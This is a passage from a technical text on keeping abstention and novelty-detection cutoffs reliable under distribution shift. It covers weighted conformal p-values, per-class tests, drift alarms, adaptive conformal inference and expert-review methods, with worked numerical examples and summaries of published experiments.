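Suppose no region of scores becomes more than B times as common among familiar inputs. Scores below the cutoff are one such region, so

$$P'(s < c) \;\le\; B \cdot P(s < c)$$

and a limit of α becomes Bα. Barber and colleagues prove a result of this form for the case where the deployment distribution is one component of the calibration distribution. If a clinic supplied a fifth of the calibration images and the system is then used only there, B is 5 and the false rejection rate is at most 25%.

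The table compares the two bounds. In the second row, the familiar inputs are the cats and trucks from the previous section, and each class's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Change | Rate before | Bound α + d | Bound Bα | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score falls from 4 to 3 | 5% | 43% | none | 26% |
| Cats rise from 20% to 60% of familiar inputs | 5% | 22% | 15% | 11% |

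The multiplicative bound is better for the change in class mix because the added error shrinks with α. It gives no guarantee when the mean score falls, because the ratio of the new density to the old is then $e^{3.5-s}$. This ratio grows without limit as the score $s$ decreases, and low scores cause abstention.

A designer who expects a shift of at most B can calibrate at α/B. With B = 5 and a 5% target, that means calibrating at 1%, which takes at least 99 examples. In the bell-curve example with novel scores centered at 2, the stricter cutoff would raise missed novelty from 36% to 63% even if no shift occurred.

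### Weighting the calibration set under covariate shift

If the designer knows how much more or less common each kind of familiar input has become, weighting can restore the original limit of α. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved this for prediction intervals. Let w(x) be the density ratio p′(x)/p(x). The weighted p-value is

$$p_w(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\, s(X_i) \le s(x)} w(X_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)}$$

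When all weights equal 1, the weighted conformal p-value is the ordinary conformal p-value. In *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2023) use a version that breaks ties at random.

To see why the weights work, suppose someone shows you two inputs, a and b, and tells you only that one came from calibration and the other from deployment. The odds that a is the deployment input are

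$$\frac{p'(a)\,p(b)}{p(a)\,p'(b)} = \frac{w(a)}{w(b)}$$

Each of the n + 1 inputs is the deployment input with probability proportional to its weight. The p-value is the share of the total weight held by inputs that score no higher than the deployment input, so the probability that it is α or less is at most α. This is the rank argument from conformal calibration, except that the inputs are not equally likely to be the deployment input.

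Suppose the lowest three of the nine calibration scores in the earlier example, which run from 0.52 to 0.99, belong to night photographs and the other six to day photographs. If night photographs make up one third of familiar inputs but two thirds of new ones, each night photograph gets a weight of 2 and each day photograph a weight of 0.5. A new night photograph scoring 0.55 then has a weighted p-value of (2 + 2)/(2 + 6 + 3), or 0.36. Its ordinary p-value is 0.2, so at α = 0.2 the ordinary rule abstains and the weighted rule answers.

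Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. Tibshirani and colleagues measure the loss with the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. In this example it is 81/13.5, so the nine photographs provide about as much information as six equally weighted ones. The method also requires that every kind of familiar deployment input could have appeared at calibration. Images from an entirely new type of scanner fail this requirement because they have no finite density ratio.

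Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from airfoils, each described by five features. They resampled the test data to create a shift and aimed for intervals that contained the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary intervals contained it 82.2% of the time, compared with 90.8% for intervals weighted by the true density ratios and 91.0% for those weighted by estimated ratios. Images have far more than five features, so this result is little evidence of how well anyone could estimate the ratios for photographs.

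Weighting also changes what counts as novel. In Jin and Candès's example of fraud detection, normal transactions differ between populations of customers. A designer can let the mix of customers shift and look only for transactions that are unusual for the customer. A change in the weighted features alone is then no reason to abstain.

Weighted p-values need more care when inputs are tested in batches. Jin and Candès show that weighting can destroy the positive dependence that Bates and colleagues' false discovery guarantee relies on, so they compute additional p-values to set a separate rejection limit for each input.

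### How novel inputs corrupt estimated weights

Designers rarely know the density ratios. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from unlabeled deployment inputs. If the classifier assigns an input probability g of coming from deployment, the input's weight is g/(1 − g). Any constant factor shared by the weights cancels out of the p-value.

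This works if deployment contains only familiar inputs. If a share γ of them is novel, with density q, the classifier learns a different ratio:

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,p'(x) + \gamma\,q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Even with a perfect estimate of this ratio, the weighted procedure no longer limits rejections of familiar inputs. It limits rejections of all deployment inputs together:

$$(1-\gamma)F + \gamma(1-M) \;\le\; \alpha$$

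where F is the false rejection rate and M the missed-novelty rate. With α = 5% and 10% of inputs novel, the system must miss at least half of them, however good its confidence score is.

Suppose familiar inputs have not shifted, and 10% of deployment inputs are novel, with scores centered at 2. If the classifier estimates the weights from the scores, calibration examples with low scores gain weight because novel inputs also score low. This correction lowers the cutoff from 2.36 to 1.73, which reduces false rejections to 1.2% but raises the share of novel inputs missed from 36% to 61%.

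When novel inputs look nothing like the calibration data, the classifier assigns a probability of 1 to their coming from deployment. Their weight is then infinite and their p-value is 1, so the system accepts them whatever their score. Tibshirani and colleagues also got infinite weights in their airfoil experiment, which had no novel inputs, and avoided them by keeping g between 0.01 and 0.99, which limits the weight to 99. But with 999 calibration examples whose weights average 1, an input with a weight of 99 has a p-value of at least 9%, so at α = 5% the system still accepts it whatever its score.

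Removing the novel inputs first would require the detector that the designer is trying to calibrate. It is safer to estimate the ratio only for a simple feature that drives the shift, such as the hospital or the time of day. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest this to avoid estimating densities in many dimensions. It also removes the bias from novel inputs if they are equally common at every hospital or hour, because they then don't change the proportion of inputs from each one.

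Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, use estimated ratios to help construct a new score, then compute an ordinary conformal p-value by ranking the new input among the calibration examples by that score. As long as the construction treats the calibration examples and the new input alike, inaccurate ratios cause the method to detect fewer novel inputs but do not break the limit on false rejections. This guarantee covers novel inputs in the deployment data but not a shift in the familiar ones, because the proof still assumes that the familiar inputs are exchangeable with the calibration set.

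### Testing an input against every class

Label shift leaves the inputs within each class unchanged, so a designer with labeled calibration examples can keep the false rejection rate at or below α for any mix of the known classes, without knowing the new mix. Leying Guan and Robert Tibshirani developed a method of this kind in 2022. The test works as follows:

1. Divide the calibration examples by their true class.
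2. For a new input, compute a conformal p-value against each class separately.
3. Reject a class if its p-value is at most α.
4. Abstain only if every class is rejected.

Consider a familiar input whose true class is "dog". The system can abstain on it only if the dog test rejects it. The input is exchangeable with the dogs in the calibration set, so this happens with probability at most α. The same is true of every class. If πₖ is the new share of class k, then

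$$F = \sum_k \pi_k\, P(\text{abstain} \mid \text{class } k) \;\le\; \sum_k \pi_k\,\alpha = \alpha$$

The system doesn't know the true class of the new input, but the argument only requires that class to be among those tested.

Cutoffs by predicted class, which Guarrera and colleagues proposed for label shift, do not have this property. The inputs that a classifier labels "cat" include misclassified dogs, and their share changes when dogs become more common. In the invented calibration set below, each predicted class has its own cutoff, which rejects exactly 5% of the inputs given that label.

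| True class | Predicted class | Examples | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 1,000 | 10 |
| Dog | Cat | 200 | 50 |
| Dog | Dog | 800 | 40 |

The system rejects 1% of the real cats and 9% of the real dogs. If dogs increase from 50% to 90% of familiar inputs, the false rejection rate rises from 5% to 8.2%. The all-classes test would keep it at or below 5%, because many of the dogs that fail the cat test would pass the dog test.

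The guarantee comes with more missed novel inputs, since a novel input needs to pass only one of the tests. If 100 classes each accept a certain kind of novel input 0.5% of the time, independently of one another, at least one class will accept 39% of those inputs. If all the tests use one shared score, such as the maximum logit, the procedure reduces to a single cutoff, the lowest of the class cutoffs. For the cats and trucks, that cutoff rejects 5% of cats and only 0.3% of trucks. It misses 63% of novel inputs with scores centered at 2, compared with 36% for the original cutoff.

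The test also needs enough examples of every class. At α = 5%, it can never rule out a class with fewer than 19 examples, and a single such class stops the system from ever abstaining.

If the designer knows the new class mix, weighting misses fewer novel inputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the weighted method to label shift by weighting each class in proportion to its new share divided by its old share. A new input's class is unknown, but giving it the largest class weight can only raise its p-value, so the limit on false rejections still holds. When the share of cats is known to rise from 20% to 60%, the weighted cutoff misses 54% of novel inputs instead of 63%.

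### Abstaining under an arbitrary shift

Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2020 that a learner can limit its errors under any change in the inputs, provided that it has unlabeled inputs from deployment as well as labeled training data. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, describe the approach and extend it. The original algorithm, Rejectron, does not put a cutoff on a confidence score. It compares classifiers that fit the training data equally well:

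1. Train a classifier h on the labeled data.
2. Search for another classifier that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such classifier exists.

The proof assumes that the correct labeling rule is one of the candidate classifiers. That rule agrees with the training labels, so when the search ends, the accepted inputs on which it disagrees with h make up at most a share ε of the deployment sample. These are the inputs the system answers wrongly. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

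The system also rarely rejects inputs like those in training, because every comparison classifier almost always agrees with h on them. Ensuring this agreement requires a lot of data. With ε = 2%, there could be almost 50 rounds, so each comparison classifier may disagree with h on only about 0.04% of training-like inputs to keep total rejections of them below 2%.

In exchange, the designer gives up any fixed limit on how often the system abstains in deployment. Goel and colleagues point out that if the new inputs have nothing in common with the old ones, even infinite training data cannot determine the right answers, and the learner has to abstain. The error limit also applies to the joint error rate, the share of all inputs that get a wrong answer, rather than to selective risk. If the system abstains often, a large share of the answers it does give could therefore be wrong.

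The assumption that the candidates include a correct rule matters most for novel classes. If every candidate can output only "cat", "dog" or "horse", none of them labels a fox correctly and the proof does not apply. The candidates would need to include a rule that marks foxes as none of these. A set that included such a rule for every possible novel class would also contain rules that mark all unfamiliar-looking inputs as novel, so the system would reject all such inputs.

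Goel and colleagues extend the idea to systems that act in many steps, such as a self-driving car trained on dry roads that drives into a blizzard. Their system compares its actions with those of a small set of alternative policies that are also consistent with the training demonstrations, and stops as soon as one of them would act differently. If Rejectron ran separately at every step, the number of demonstrations needed would grow with the square of the number of steps. For deterministic policies with a bounded total cost, their method avoids this quadratic growth.

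### Limits on wrong answers and missed novelty

Several of these arguments also limit wrong answers, although the limit is often on the joint error rate. In the table, J is this rate on familiar inputs before the shift.

| What the designer knows or has | Limit on false rejections | Limit on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d between the old and new distributions | α + d | Joint rate of J + d |
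| No region becomes more than B times as common | Bα | Joint rate of BJ |
| Exact density ratios | α | A chosen share of the answers, on average |
| Each class looks as before | α | None |
| Recognizable groups, each unchanged inside | α, with a cutoff for each group | A certified selective risk |
| Unlabeled deployment inputs, correct rule among the candidates | About ε, for unshifted inputs only | Joint rate of about ε |

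The bounds with d and B apply to any event, including "the system answers and is wrong", as long as d and B also account for which answers are right. Dividing the bound on that event by coverage, which the designer can measure without labels, gives a limit on selective risk. Suppose J was 1.9%, B is 1.5 and the system now answers 90% of its inputs. Then at most 2.85% of inputs get a wrong answer, so at most 3.2% of the answers are wrong. This calculation no longer holds if novel inputs appear, because they had probability zero at calibration, so no finite B covers them.

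When the density ratios are known, the method of Jin and Candès can limit selective risk directly. It selects cases whose unknown outcome is probably above a threshold and controls the expected share of mistaken selections. If the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the system answers the selected questions, and a mistaken selection is a wrong answer. The method requires calibration examples with known outcomes, and the shift must not have changed the chance of a right answer to any given input.

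The all-classes test gives no such limit. An input can pass the test for dogs while the classifier labels it a cat. For selective risk, the groups must be ones the system can recognize, such as the subject of a question. If at most 10% of the answers in each group are wrong, the same is true of any mixture of the groups. Salem and colleagues use this property in the separate group cutoffs that withstood their harder mix of questions. With these cutoffs, the share of science questions that their two stronger models answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single cutoff. Their tests also reused calibration data between levels of the group hierarchy, which loosens the guarantee by an amount they measured at under 1% on average but about 34% in the worst case.

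No guarantee in the table uses familiar data alone to limit missed novelty, because P and P′ both describe familiar inputs and neither determines which novel inputs will arrive. The result for arbitrary shifts comes closest. If the candidate rules include a correct one that marks novel inputs as novel, accepting a novel input and giving it a known label counts as an error, so γM is at most ε. If 5% of inputs are novel and ε is 2%, the system would miss at most 40% of the novel inputs. That limit depends on unlabeled deployment inputs, which a designer does not have when setting a cutoff in advance.

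## Correcting the cutoff after deployment

A deployed system collects information that the designer lacked when choosing the cutoff. It already computes scores for new inputs, and these are enough to hold the rejection rate steady or to notice a change. Limiting wrong answers or missed novel inputs generally requires labels too, including labels for some accepted inputs.

### Resetting the cutoff to a percentile of recent scores

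The easiest fix is to reapply the percentile rule to the last few thousand inputs. If scores for familiar inputs have fallen and no novel inputs have arrived, this brings the false rejection rate back to 5%.

Recent inputs can include novel ones, unlike a clean calibration set. The reset then fixes the share of all inputs that the system rejects, not the false rejection rate or the missed-novelty rate. Suppose familiar scores stay centered at 4, the old cutoff is 2.36, and novel inputs, with scores centered at 2, become more common.

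| Novel share of inputs | Reset cutoff | False rejection | Missed novelty | Novel inputs accepted per 10,000, old cutoff | Novel inputs accepted per 10,000, reset cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.05 | 2.5% | 48% | 181 | 241 |
| 10% | 1.73 | 1.2% | 61% | 361 | 605 |
| 30% | 1.02 | 0.1% | 84% | 1,084 | 2,510 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.05% | 90% | 1,806 | 4,503 |

Many low-scoring novel inputs lower the percentile and therefore the cutoff, so the system accepts most of them. As with weights estimated from a mixture, a better confidence score can't prevent this. If half of the inputs are novel, the system has to accept at least 90% of the novel ones.

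The reset also removes a warning sign. With the old cutoff, a rise in the novel share from zero to 30% would push the rejection rate from 5% to 23%, and someone would probably ask why. With regular resets, the rate stays at 5%. As Vishwakarma and colleagues point out, the cutoff that holds the share of novel inputs missed to a given level depends only on the scores of novel inputs, not on how common they are. A rise in the novel share is therefore no reason to move the cutoff.

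### What an unlabeled mixture can reveal

Recent inputs are more useful if the designer compares them with the calibration set instead of replacing it. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, study a learner that has a familiar sample and an unlabeled sample that may contain novel inputs. If p is the density of familiar inputs, q the density of novel ones and γ the novel share, the density of the unlabeled sample divided by that of the familiar sample is

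$$(1-\gamma) + \gamma\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

This ratio increases with q/p, so it ranks inputs in the same order. Rejecting the inputs with the highest q/p catches as many novel inputs as possible at any given false rejection rate. A designer can therefore train a classifier to tell the two samples apart, use its output as a new score, and set the false rejection rate on separate familiar data. The designer doesn't need labeled novel inputs or the value of γ. Scott and Blanchard's *Novelty Detection*, an earlier version of the work, reports that such detectors approach the best possible one as data accumulate, whatever the distribution of novel inputs.

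The method can correct a score that ranks inputs the wrong way. In the earlier case where novel scores center at 6, the unlabeled sample would contain too many high scores, and the new rule would reject scores above 5.64. It would still reject 5% of familiar inputs, but it would miss only 36% of novel ones instead of nearly all.

All this assumes that familiar inputs have not changed since calibration. If they have, the classifier treats the change as novelty. For example, if a hospital bought a new scanner, the classifier would learn to reject scans of familiar diseases from that machine.

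Calculating the missed-novelty rate M also requires γ. Suppose the false rejection rate is 5% and the system accepts 89.1% of all inputs. The coverage formula then gives M = 36% if 10% of inputs are novel, and M = 66% if 20% are novel.

We can estimate γ from the ratio above, because the ratio falls to 1 − γ at scores that novel inputs never reach. If 10% of the unlabeled inputs are novel and their scores are centered at 2, then 15.9% of familiar inputs and 14.3% of unlabeled ones score above 5. The ratio is 0.90, so the estimate of γ is about 10%. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, chance alone would give this estimate a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

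This calculation also assumes that no part of the novel distribution looks exactly like the familiar one. Suppose a fifth of the novel inputs have the same scores as familiar inputs. The calculation counts them as familiar, so it estimates γ at 8% instead of 10% and missed novelty at 36% instead of 48%. The miscounted inputs are the novel ones that the system is most likely to accept.

### Drift alarms

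A drift alarm compares a batch of recent inputs with batches from calibration. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, built one for prior-fitted networks, which classify rows of a table after reading a labeled training set as part of their input. Their test, called CALD, works as follows:

1. Set aside some labeled familiar examples, the anchor set.
2. Take an unlabeled batch of familiar inputs and record the model's predictions for it.
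3. Briefly train the last layers of the model to get the anchor set right while contradicting its recorded predictions for the batch.
4. Record the loss on the anchor set, then restore the original model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with K familiar batches.
6. In deployment, do the same with each new batch and raise an alarm if the anchor loss is below the 5th percentile of the K recorded losses.

The two training goals conflict when the batch resembles the anchor set, because training to contradict predictions on the batch also makes predictions on the anchor set worse. The conflict is weaker when the batch differs from the anchor set, so the final anchor loss is lower.

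If nothing has changed, the new batch is exchangeable with the calibration batches, and the false alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1). With α = 5% and the K = 50 calibration batches that Nguyen and colleagues used, the limit is 7.0%. A team that tested one batch an hour could get 1.7 false alarms a day on average. The limit also holds only if the settings are fixed in advance. For their main results, the researchers chose learning rates using data they knew had shifted, so the limit does not cover those results. They report that a fixed learning rate detected shifts about as well on average and kept false alarms close to the limit.

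They tested 14 shifts and called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table gives the share of batches that set off the alarm for seven of these shifts, with the models TabPFN and TabICL.

| Data | Change in accuracy (points) | Alarms, TabPFN | Alarms, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | +9.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes readmissions | +2.3 | 92% | 100% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 98% | 100% |
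| Faces (CelebA) | −4.5 | 73% | 3% |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | −8.9 | 19% | 100% |
| Heart disease | −15.6 | 71% | 71% |
| Forest cover | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |

An alarm is evidence that the batch no longer comes from the calibration distribution. It is weaker evidence of harm, since alarms were almost constant on the diabetes data while accuracy improved. Accuracy can also fall without an alarm. TabPFN lost nearly nine points of accuracy on the tissue images, but the alarm missed four in five batches. Many of the 15 older methods compared did worse on harmless shifts because they raised an alarm at nearly every change.

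An alarm also doesn't show where the cutoff should go, because it doesn't distinguish a misplaced cutoff from a greater overlap between familiar and novel scores. Nguyen and colleagues say their test does not cover pure label shift or inputs from unknown classes. Rare novel inputs would be hard to detect with any test on batches of 128, because each batch contains only about one novel input when 1% of inputs are novel.

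### A stricter cutoff after an alarm

One response to an alarm is to switch to a stricter cutoff prepared in advance. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, developed such a system for language models that choose from a list of options. A small model estimates the risk of error from signals such as the highest probability, its margin over the next one and the number of options. The system then chooses a cutoff:

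- For inputs that resemble a known source of data, it uses a cutoff certified on labeled examples from that source, by testing cutoffs in a fixed order with the Clopper-Pearson bound.
- For inputs that resemble no known source, and for every input after an alarm, it uses the stricter of two certified cutoffs. One comes from familiar data and the other from two stand-in data sets.

The certificates hold with 90% confidence for known sources. Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that no such guarantee is possible for shifts the system has not encountered, so they measured how often the error rate among the answers given exceeded the 10% limit. They ran 27 tests on each of two Qwen3 models, using nine shifted data sets and three training runs. The cutoffs in the first two rows for each model come from familiar and stand-in data combined.

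| Model | Method | Coverage | Wrong answers among those given | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | Maximum softmax, one cutoff | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| | Learned uncertainty score, one cutoff | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| | Full system | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 of 27 |
| | Stricter cutoff for every input | 32.8% | 5.8% | 3 of 27 |
| 4 billion parameters | Maximum softmax, one cutoff | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
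| | Learned uncertainty score, one cutoff | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
| | Full system | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 of 27 |
| | Stricter cutoff for every input | 52.7% | 3.8% | 2 of 27 |

The learned score helped more than the choice between cutoffs. The full system was no more reliable than a single cutoff with the uncertainty score, and the "3–5 of 27" figure in the paper's abstract refers to that simpler version. Using the stricter cutoff for every input gave the fewest violations, but Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after seeing the results and say it needs confirmation.

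Some of the error rates are low because the systems rarely answered. On two of the data sets, both with many answer options, the systems answered almost nothing, and a system that gives no answers can't exceed the limit. The results at a 5% limit are uninformative for the same reason. The full system had no violations there, but it answered 0% of shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one.

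Saeed and colleagues also simulated streams in which the data changed halfway through. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the smaller model's error after the change exceeded the 10% limit in 98% of streams with the single cutoff and in 44% with the system that switched after an alarm. For the larger model, the figures were 100% and 84%. On CLINC150, a set of customer requests that included many that fit none of the listed options, switching reduced the smaller model's coverage from 14% to 5% and raised the share of streams above the limit from 20% to 38%.

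The right alarm depends on the type of shift. An alarm based on the distance between new inputs and familiar ones detected 97% to 98% of complete changes of subject, usually within about 12 inputs. It detected almost no changes in class mix, because each input still looked familiar. A test that counted how often the model chose each label detected 95% to 99% of changes in class mix after about 36 inputs. Its false alarm rates were 6% and 10%, above the 5% target.

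In another experiment, which resembles encountering a novel class, the researchers deleted the correct option from some questions, leaving only wrong answers. The question text was unchanged, so the system never treated these inputs as unfamiliar. It answered about 60% of them with either model.

### Labels from a random sample

A random sample of labels can show whether an alarm matters. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) propose drawing inputs at random from a recent window, obtaining their labels and computing an upper bound on the window's error rate. If the bound exceeds the target, the system stops answering and sends inputs to a fallback. With a chosen probability, the bound holds at every check, no matter how often the system checks or how the data have shifted.

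The sample used to check a cutoff should come from the answers the system gave. If 2 of 100 sampled answers are wrong, the Clopper-Pearson bound puts selective risk at no more than 6.2% with 95% confidence. That bound is for a single check, and one that must hold across repeated checks is higher. The result also describes the recent period sampled, so it applies to future inputs only if conditions stay the same.

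With more labels, a designer can retrain the model and certify a new cutoff. Saeed and colleagues retrained on 300 examples from each new source and used 160 others to certify the cutoff. On the customer requests, the system had answered nothing with its old cutoffs. After retraining and with a new cutoff, the smaller model answered 44.5% of requests and got 4.5% of those answers wrong, while the larger answered 67.0% and got 3.5% wrong. On financial news, the smaller model answered only about five of 400 test questions, too few to measure an error rate, and got two wrong.

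### Adaptive conformal inference

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for settings where the correct answer becomes known after each prediction. They applied it to prediction sets, where an error means the set omits the correct answer. For abstention, an error can mean rejecting a familiar input.

The system abstains when the conformal p-value is at most αₜ, and this level changes over time. Let eₜ be 1 if the system rejects the t-th familiar input and 0 if it accepts it. With a target α and a step size η, the update is

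$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - e_t)$$

With α = 5% and η = 0.01, each false rejection lowers the level by 0.0095 and each correct acceptance raises it by 0.0005, so one false rejection offsets 19 correct acceptances.

Adding up the first T updates gives

$$\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \eta\Big(\alpha T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\Big)$$

The left side can't grow without limit. If αₜ falls below 0, the system rejects nothing and the level rises again. If it exceeds 1, the system rejects everything and the level falls. Dividing by ηT gives the guarantee:

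$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\eta}{\eta T}$$

This argument requires no assumptions about the inputs, so the guarantee holds under any shift. If the level starts at 5%, the average false rejection rate over 10,000 familiar inputs is within one percentage point of the target. Over 1,000 inputs, the margin is 9.6 points, which is too wide to be very useful. A larger step narrows the margin sooner but makes the cutoff jump more after each error.

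The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A system that rejected every familiar input on one day in 20 and none on the other days would meet a 5% target.

The method also depends on what counts as an error. If every rejection counts, it needs no labels, but it controls only the overall rejection rate and fails when many inputs are novel, just as percentile resets do. A designer could instead update only on novel inputs, raising the level after each one accepted and lowering it slightly after each one rejected. This would keep the average share of novel inputs accepted near its target for any sequence of novel inputs, but someone would have to identify every novel input, including the accepted ones. If 1% of inputs were novel, collecting 10,000 novel inputs would take a million inputs in total.

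### Expert review that limits missed novelty

Vishwakarma and colleagues reduce the labeling by having experts check only some of the accepted inputs. Their method has five steps:

1. Start with the cutoff so high that experts review every input.
2. Once the cutoff has come down, send every rejected input to an expert, along with each accepted input with probability p.
3. Use the novel inputs found so far to estimate the missed-novelty rate at each possible cutoff, giving those found among accepted inputs a weight of 1/p.
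4. Add a margin for sampling error to each estimate.
5. Move to the lowest cutoff whose estimate plus margin is at most α, and repeat.

The random checks are essential, since rejected inputs alone contain no examples of missed novelty. Suppose experts have found 950 novel inputs below the cutoff and 10 above it, and p is 20%. The 10 represent about 50, so the estimated missed-novelty rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. (The printed formula seems to divide by the 960 that experts identified, which would give a slightly more cautious 5.2%.)

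The margin accounts for testing every cutoff at every moment. If Q, the distribution of novel inputs, stays the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ, missed novelty remains at or below α at all times after an initial period. Familiar data cannot provide this limit, which comes from actual draws from Q.

The waiting time depends on how quickly novel inputs arrive. The table below shows averages over ten runs on simulated scores, with α = 5% and p = 20%. The last column shows when missed novelty came within 2.5 percentage points of the 5% allowed, so that the cutoff was no longer much stricter than necessary.

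| Novel share | Inputs before the cutoff first came down | Novel inputs among them | Inputs until within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 | 37,534 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 | 32,473 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 | 17,312 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 | 6,500 |

Experts reviewed every input until they had seen about 354 novel ones, regardless of what share of inputs was novel. That figure is optimistic because the experiments used a smaller margin than the proven one, with constants tuned by simulating coin tosses. With 1,000 possible cutoffs and the δ of 20% used in the experiments, experts would have to see about 16,600 novel inputs before the proven margin shrank to 5%. If 2.5% of inputs were novel, they would have to review more than 660,000 inputs to see that many.

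Reviews continue after that. In the earlier bell-curve example, a 5% limit on missed novelty means rejecting 36% of familiar inputs. If 5% of inputs are novel, experts review about half of all inputs, counting both rejected inputs and random checks. Lowering p would reduce the number of reviews but widen the margin.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, a fixed cutoff that accepted 95% of familiar images missed far more than 5% of novel ones. The adaptive cutoff stayed within that 5% limit, but a version without the margin exceeded it, so the estimate alone was not enough. *ASAT* (2025) uses the same kind of review to update both the confidence score and the cutoff, which could help when familiar and novel scores overlap too much for any cutoff to work well.

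The guarantee no longer applies when the kind of novelty changes. Suppose experts have seen 10,000 novel inputs with scores centered at 0, and the cutoff has settled at 1.645, where the system misses 5% of them. New kinds of input then arrive with scores centered at 2, and the system misses 64% of those. After 1,000 of these new inputs, the miss rate estimated from the whole history is still about 10%.

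Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore estimate how much novelty the cutoff misses from a window of the most recent novel inputs. In their test, the novel inputs were digits, house numbers and textures for the first 50,000 inputs, then photographs more like the familiar ones. A window of 5,000 detected changes sooner than one of 10,000, but its wider margin kept the cutoff stricter than necessary. With the proven margin and 1,000 possible cutoffs, neither window would ever hold enough novel inputs to lower the cutoff.

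The system declares a change when the estimate minus the margin exceeds α. In the most cautious version, it then empties the window and sends every input to experts again, so missed novelty falls to zero at once. Until the system detects the change, however, missed novelty can exceed the limit.
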